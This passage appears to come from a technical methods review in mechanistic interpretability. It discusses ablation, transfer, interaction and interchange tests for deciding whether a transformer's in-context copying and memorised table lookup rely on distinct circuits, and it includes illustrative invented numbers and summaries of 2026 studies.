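| Fartale and colleagues | Removed recall and reasoning sets | — | Each set tested on both tasks | — |

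None of these experiments ran a proposed set of components with the rest of the model ablated, so the faithfulness of the sets is unknown. None removed one set for context retrieval and another for stored recall, then tested both functions on prompts where the context and stored knowledge don't conflict. A test of the switch model would also need to insert a different retrieved answer and a different stored answer separately, and check that each affects only its own function. The patches in the last column only change a preference or restore an answer.

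## Which tests together would establish distinct rather than overlapping functions?

No single test is enough. The best case for a functional split would combine three results:

- Copying circuits and table circuits fail at each other's task in both directions, although circuits from repeated searches for the same task can replace each other.
- Removing set A harms copying, removing set B harms table lookup, and this crossed pattern persists after the experimenter removes further components, including likely backups.
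- Interchange interventions can change the retrieved digit $R$ while leaving the stored digit $S$ alone, and the reverse. They do so on letters that the researcher did not use to find the states, and under a class of alignment maps chosen in advance.

This combination is inferred from what each test can rule out by itself, and none of the papers behind the tests shows that it is sufficient. A network could meet all three conditions and still work in some way that nobody thought to test.

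### Which tests separate the four arrangements

The table shows the expected result of each test under the four arrangements that could produce the same two sets. A "shared part" is a component that appears in both circuits.

| Test | Separate functions | Separate functions with shared parts | One mechanism, two routes | Roles that change with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on the other task | Fails both ways | Fails both ways | Fails both ways | May succeed if the circuits come from many letters |
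| Remove A, then B | Crossed damage | Crossed damage | Crossed damage | Damage differs between letters |
| Remove the shared parts | No shared parts to remove | Both tasks fail | Both tasks fail | Both tasks fail, on different letters |
| Patch a shared part from a copy run (K 5) into a table run (K 7) | No shared part to patch | Answer is 3 or 7 | Answer is 5 | Depends on the letter |
| Patch $R$ and $S$ separately, with mixed cues and queries | A two-variable model fits | A two-variable model fits | No two-variable model fits | A fixed map fails on some letters |
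| Repeat every test for each letter | Same results | Same results | Same results | Results differ |

The first three arrangements have the same entries in the first two rows, so failed transfer and crossed damage can occur together even if a single head does all the retrieving.

The fourth row helps to identify such a head. If the shared part only reads the cue, patching it from a copy run can make the table run switch to copying, but the table run then copies the 7 from its own prompt. If the shared part fetches the digit, the patch transfers the 5 from the copy run. Patching a late MLP block that sharpens any answer would also transfer the 5, so this test works only for parts that act before or during retrieval.

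In the fifth row, the researcher has to score both the switch model and the early-cue model, since each has separate variables for $R$ and $S$.

### Damage, transfer and interaction

Let $s_f(K)$ be the model's average score on task $f$ after the experimenter removes the set $K$, where $f$ is $c$ for copying or $t$ for table lookup. The damage from removing a further set $X$ is

$$d_f(X \mid K) = s_f(K) - s_f(K \cup X).$$

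When $K$ is empty, this is the ordinary damage $d_f(X)$. The damage matrix collects the four ordinary values:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} d_c(A) & d_t(A) \\ d_c(B) & d_t(B) \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the functions are distinct, values on the main diagonal should be large, and values elsewhere should be no larger than those from random sets of components. The same should hold when $K$ is not empty, unless $K$ contains something a task needs.

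The transfer matrix has the same layout:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} T_{cc} & T_{ct} \\ T_{tc} & T_{tt} \end{pmatrix}.$$

$T_{fg}$ is the faithfulness on task $g$ of a circuit extracted from task $f$. The diagonal values $T_{ff}$ must be measured on new prompts, which for table lookup must also use new letters.

The third quantity compares removing both sets with removing each alone:

$$I_f(A,B) = d_f(A \cup B) - d_f(A) - d_f(B).$$

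If the two effects simply add up, the interaction is zero. Rearranging the formula gives

$$I_f(A,B) = d_f(B \mid A) - d_f(B),$$

so the interaction is also the amount by which the damage from removing B grows once A has gone. If B contains backup copiers, $I_c(A,B)$ will be positive.

Accuracy is a poor score for this purpose because, unlike the logit margin, it can't fall below zero. If removing A lowers copying accuracy by 80 points and removing B lowers it by 30, removing both cannot lower it by 110, so the formula will give a negative interaction whatever the mechanism.

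### A clear split and a partial overlap

The following numbers are invented. Both models have an intact margin of 6.0 on each task. Removing a random set of the same size lowers the margin by at most 0.3, and the interaction between two random sets is at most 0.3. Each cell lists the value for copying first and table lookup second.

| Measurement (copying / table lookup) | Clear split | Partial overlap |
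|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing A | 5.6 / 0.2 | 3.0 / 0.2 |
| Damage from removing B | 0.1 / 5.2 | 0.3 / 4.8 |
| Damage from removing both | 5.8 / 5.5 | 5.7 / 5.1 |
| Interaction | 0.1 / 0.1 | 2.4 / 0.1 |
| Recovered by copying circuits | 95% / 3% | 94% / 6% |
| Recovered by table circuits | 5% / 93% | 41% / 92% |

In the first model, every measurement is consistent with two distinct functions. Each set of components matters for one task, the effects are additive, and neither circuit can do the other's task. A single mechanism with two routes would explain these results equally well, so the researcher still has to run the interchange tests.

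The second model also has crossed damage, and each set damages the other task no more than chance. These results alone would lead a researcher to report a double dissociation, even though B can also copy. Removing B reduces copying performance by 0.3 while A is present and by 2.7 once A has been removed. The transfer matrix is further evidence that B can copy, since table circuits recover 41% of the copying score.

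B might copy all the time or only after A is removed. To find out, the experimenter can remove A while holding B's outputs at their values in the intact model. If B is a backup that does little copying while A is present, the loss in copying should rise from 3.0 to about 5.4, because B can no longer compensate for A's removal.

The overlap may also come from a badly drawn boundary. B might contain two heads that can copy, along with an MLP block that holds the table. Moving those heads out of B would give a better pair of sets, but the researcher would then have to repeat the tests on new prompts, because they used the old ones to choose the new boundary.

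Interchange tests on the intact model could miss the spare copier. If A supplies nearly all of the copied digit in ordinary use, patching A's output will change the answer as predicted, and the score may be as high as in the first model.

### Finding the parts that take over

An experimenter can't remove every subset of a large model's components, so checking that crossed damage survives further removals requires a practical search. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose one that follows from the interaction formula. They remove a known set of components, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining component. The search needs only two runs per component, plus two shared reference runs.

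They tested the search on the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Removing these heads together with their eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The search ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model alone. They also prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model is guaranteed to find backups, because a completely dormant backup can look identical to a component that does nothing.

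Their most useful control for a memory claim was to remove other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the size of their effect on the output. After these removals, the search no longer found the backups, so the backups' growth in importance depended on which heads were removed and was not a general effect of damage. Holding the backups at their intact outputs also made the loss of the name movers much more harmful, so the backups had compensated for that loss.

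The ranking still contained false positives. Its average precision, which is higher when the backups are ranked nearer the top, was only 0.557. A high-ranking member of B is therefore a candidate copying backup, and the experimenter has to confirm its role on new prompts.

Reports of interactions can be confusing because "redundancy" can refer to either a positive or a negative value. The interaction is positive when two heads act as an OR gate, where either one is enough, and negative when they act as an AND gate, where the answer needs both. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) calls a negative value redundancy and reports −1.806 for heads and MLP neurons in one medical model, from a single unreplicated measurement. Backup heads are redundant in the sense that either one is enough, so their interaction is positive. Publishing the damage from ablating each component alone and both together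 avoids the ambiguity.

A small interaction between A and B can also hide larger interactions among their components. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the damage from removing a group equals the sum of its members' single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A group of twenty components has more than a million such subsets, and their interaction terms can cancel. In GPT-2 small, removing all 144 heads lowered the margin for indirect objects by 3.68, while removing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by roughly 4.7.

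Even one pair of heads can interact both cooperatively and redundantly. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) splits each pair's interaction into these two parts. For pairs of S-inhibition heads, the cooperative part averaged 0.200 and the redundant part averaged 0.039. A single net value would have hidden the redundant part. In the memory task, the interaction could likewise be positive for some letters and negative for others, so its average alone is not enough.

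### Two known routes in small transformers

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a test on a task very similar to the running example. The researchers had found that copying circuits for rare and common words were interchangeable even though they overlapped little, so they needed to know whether their methods could detect a real difference.

Each prompt has a cue, six different random tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Under one cue, the model must give the token that followed the query earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it must instead look up the query in a fixed table that it memorised in training, which assigns one token to each of the 512 in the vocabulary. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different answers.

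The researchers trained ten small transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer, which differed only in their random seeds. Seven learned both rules with over 99% accuracy. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked these seven by ablation. They replaced the outputs of all the heads in the last three layers with averages, then did the same for the MLP blocks in those layers. A model passed if ablating the heads lowered its accuracy by at least 50 points on one rule and kept it within 10 points of normal on the other, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse.

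Six of the seven models passed. In one of them, removing the attention heads lowered copying from 100% to 0% and left table lookup at 100%. Removing the MLP blocks lowered table lookup to 20% and left copying at 99%. The seventh model failed because its table lookup also used attention, and the researchers excluded it.

They then extracted three circuits for each rule and three for an even mixture of the two, using the same search method as in the frequency-band study. All six models met the three criteria set in advance: a transfer efficiency below 50% between the rules, transfer of at least 80% between repeated extractions, and an overlap at least 0.15 higher within a rule than between rules.

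| Measurement | Average over six models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of circuits on their own rule | 0.999 |
| Transfer between repeated extractions for one rule | 0.999 |
| Accuracy of circuits on the other rule | 0.577 |
| Transfer efficiency between rules | −0.056 |
| Overlap within a rule | 0.789 |
| Overlap between rules | 0.211 |
| Overlap expected from circuit size alone | 0.141 |

The transfer efficiency of −0.056 means that the edges specific to one rule slightly reduced performance on the other rule on average. When the researchers shortened the copying prompts for a Pythia model, the circuits for the original and shortened prompts overlapped by only 0.539, but their transfer efficiency was 96.7%. The methods can therefore distinguish two routes from two versions of one route, at least when the difference is this large.

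The accuracy of 0.577 on the other rule should be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. The researchers scored each rule's answer against the answer the other rule would give, so a circuit with no preference would score about 0.5. An average near 0.5 could also come from one circuit that often succeeds at the other rule and another that strongly prefers the wrong answer. A claim that transfer fails in both directions should therefore be supported by a separate score for each direction.

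The overlap of 0.211 is also higher than chance would produce for circuits of these sizes. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and the table circuits had 29 to 47. At the midpoints of those ranges, 82 and 38 edges, an overlap of 0.211 means about 21 shared edges, compared with about 15 by chance. Those 21 edges would be more than half of the table circuit. This fits separate functions with shared parts better than complete separation.

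### What the positive control proves

The models had to show a double dissociation before the circuit analysis began, so the circuit results aren't an independent discovery of the split. If table lookup survives without the later heads, a search that discards unnecessary edges should leave most of those heads' connections out of the table circuit, which should then be unable to copy. The control shows that the search and the transfer test can recover a split that ablation has already revealed.

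For these six models, the ablation check is the more informative result about memory. When the researchers removed all the later heads together, copying collapsed but table answers survived, so those heads cannot be retrieving both kinds of answer. This rules out the version of the one-mechanism, two-route account in which a later head retrieves every answer. Removing only a few selected heads would not have ruled it out, because such a shared head could have been left in place.

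The excluded model would have been a harder test because its table lookup depended on attention, as factual recall seems to in language models such as GPT-J. The analysis might have given it an intermediate transfer score, or it might have wrongly indicated a clean split or a single mechanism. Testing the six admitted models can't reveal which would have happened, because all of them had the clear separation the analysis was meant to find.

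Six of the seven models that learned both rules developed this separation without being forced to, which is some evidence about what training produces. But the models were tiny, the prompts always had the same layout, and the table never changed during training. The researchers acknowledge that the control does not show whether their methods would detect competing mechanisms in pretrained models.

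The circuit analysis in the control measured overlap, transfer and shared edges. It did not patch $R$ and $S$ separately or measure the interaction between the two groups, so even this favourable case has only part of the combined evidence. The control's admission check also applies to whole groups of heads and MLP blocks, so it gives little evidence about which individual components do each job.

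### What to state before running the tests

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experimental result to support a causal claim. For example, copying may fail after removing A because A does the copying, or because the ablation put later layers into an abnormal state. The measured loss is the same in both cases, so the researcher needs an assumption about the ablation to prefer the first explanation.

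Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state these assumptions openly, as economists do when they make causal claims. They propose five requirements. A paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. The protocol itself is stricter on the fourth point, requiring a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible counterexample for every core assumption.

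Three of the assumptions they list for activation patching apply directly to memory. Circuit completeness means the chosen components account for every causal pathway. Pathway exclusivity means the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route. Metric sufficiency means the score reflects the property in the claim. For causal abstraction, they also assume that the search finds genuine alignments rather than artefacts of optimisation. High interchange intervention accuracy does not test that assumption.

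Their evidence that researchers neglect such statements is mixed. One coder examined ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions. Two coders then found none in thirty papers, but they worked from abstracts and details such as titles and venues, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, since a reader needs to know the assumptions even if papers rarely omit them.

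A claim about separate memory functions needs a granularity, a range of inputs and an ablation method, none of which are in Lin and Liu's lists. Besides the large gap between edge-level and source-level scores, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports small differences between word-frequency bands in how the models used shared edges at different token positions. A claim that two functions use different components needs a different test from a claim that they use different positions in the same component.

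The choice of intervention can matter just as much. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching a circuit with ablating it in five cases, and the two effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852. The paper treats them as answers to different questions, so a researcher who runs both cannot report only the result that favours separate functions.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a similar problem within patching. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium, they ranked heads twice, once by corrupting them in a normal run and once by restoring them in a corrupted run. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. If such a ranking is used to choose the members of A and B, the plan should state the direction of the patch.

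Here is what a plan for the copy-or-table task might contain:

| Statement in advance | Possible choice | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole heads and MLP blocks, with circuits scored edge by edge | One component is essential to both lookups |
| Input range | Two to twenty pairs, several layouts, and letters kept for the final test | The pattern disappears for some letters or layouts |
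| Ablation method | Averages over prompts that vary the pairs and the query, then resample ablation as a check | Only one method gives crossed damage |
| Completeness | B contains no backup for copying | B's effect on copying grows after A has gone |
| Pathway exclusivity | Patches act through routes that ordinary prompts use | Removing the usual writers to the patched states changes nothing |
| Score | Logit margin, plus the full list of wrong answers | A and B only shift the balance between two intact answers |
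| Alignment maps | Rotations with a fixed number of dimensions | An untrained copy scores about as well |

The entry for each choice has to include a numerical cutoff, such as how large an interaction would refute the claim. The three criteria for the two-route models are a good example because their cutoffs were specific enough for the result to fail.

Theory can narrow the choice of alignment maps further. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the space of possible maps is almost unlimited without theoretical constraints, and proposes using linguistic theory to supply them. For copying from the prompt, the transformer's architecture supplies a constraint, because a state at the last position can hold $R$ only if attention has brought information there from the position of the right pair. A proposed location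 that receives no such information must be wrong, even if it scores well.

Evidence for separate functions applies only to the range of inputs tested. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that interventions support claims about cause and effect but don't necessarily predict what a model will do on unseen examples. Crossed damage on prompts with two pairs therefore doesn't establish separate functions on prompts with two hundred. The researcher can test the longer prompts or restrict the claim to the shorter ones.

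### The claims that partial results support

Most experiments will produce only some of these results, but they can still support a useful claim if its wording matches what the experimenter did.

| Results | Claim they support | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Low overlap between the two circuits | The searches selected different connections | One mechanism with interchangeable parts |
| Removing A harms copying; no other task tested | Copying depends on A under this ablation | A is needed for everything |
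| Removing A harms copying and spares table lookup | Copying depends on A more than table lookup does | Copying is easier to disrupt |
| Crossed damage from A and B | The two tasks depend differently on the two sets | A shared retriever, a shift in balance or hidden backups |
| Crossed damage and small interactions over many subsets | The tested subsets gave no sign that one set can replace the other | An untested backup, or a shared retriever |
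| Good transfer within each task and poor transfer between them | Each circuit lacks something that the other task needs | The missing part only prepares the input to a shared retriever |
| Separate patches for $R$ and $S$ that pass on new inputs | The model has two memory variables | Both variables lie in the same components |

The labels that papers use can be stronger than their results. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports a "double dissociation" in OLMo-2, where masking retrieval heads destroyed recall from the prompt and masking random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5, masking retrieval heads lowered the score for recall from the prompt from 1.00 to 0.58, while masking random heads left it at 1.00. The random-head results show that the damage is specific to the chosen heads, but both removals tested only recall from the prompt, so the comparison provides no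 evidence about stored recall.

Gema and colleagues tested more than one function, including factual recall, so their ablations support the claim in the third row of the table. They call the heads "retrieval-specific", which is reasonable if the term means specific compared with the tasks they tested.

When the three main tests disagree, a researcher can sometimes identify the kind of overlap involved. If $R$ and $S$ pass the interchange tests but removing any important head harms both tasks, the researcher can claim two variables but not two sets of components. In another case, damage is crossed and transfer fails, but patching one shared head changes both kinds of answer to the digit that head carried in the source run. If no earlier states behave like $R$ and $S$ in that case, the better explanation is that A and B prepare different inputs for one retrieval step.
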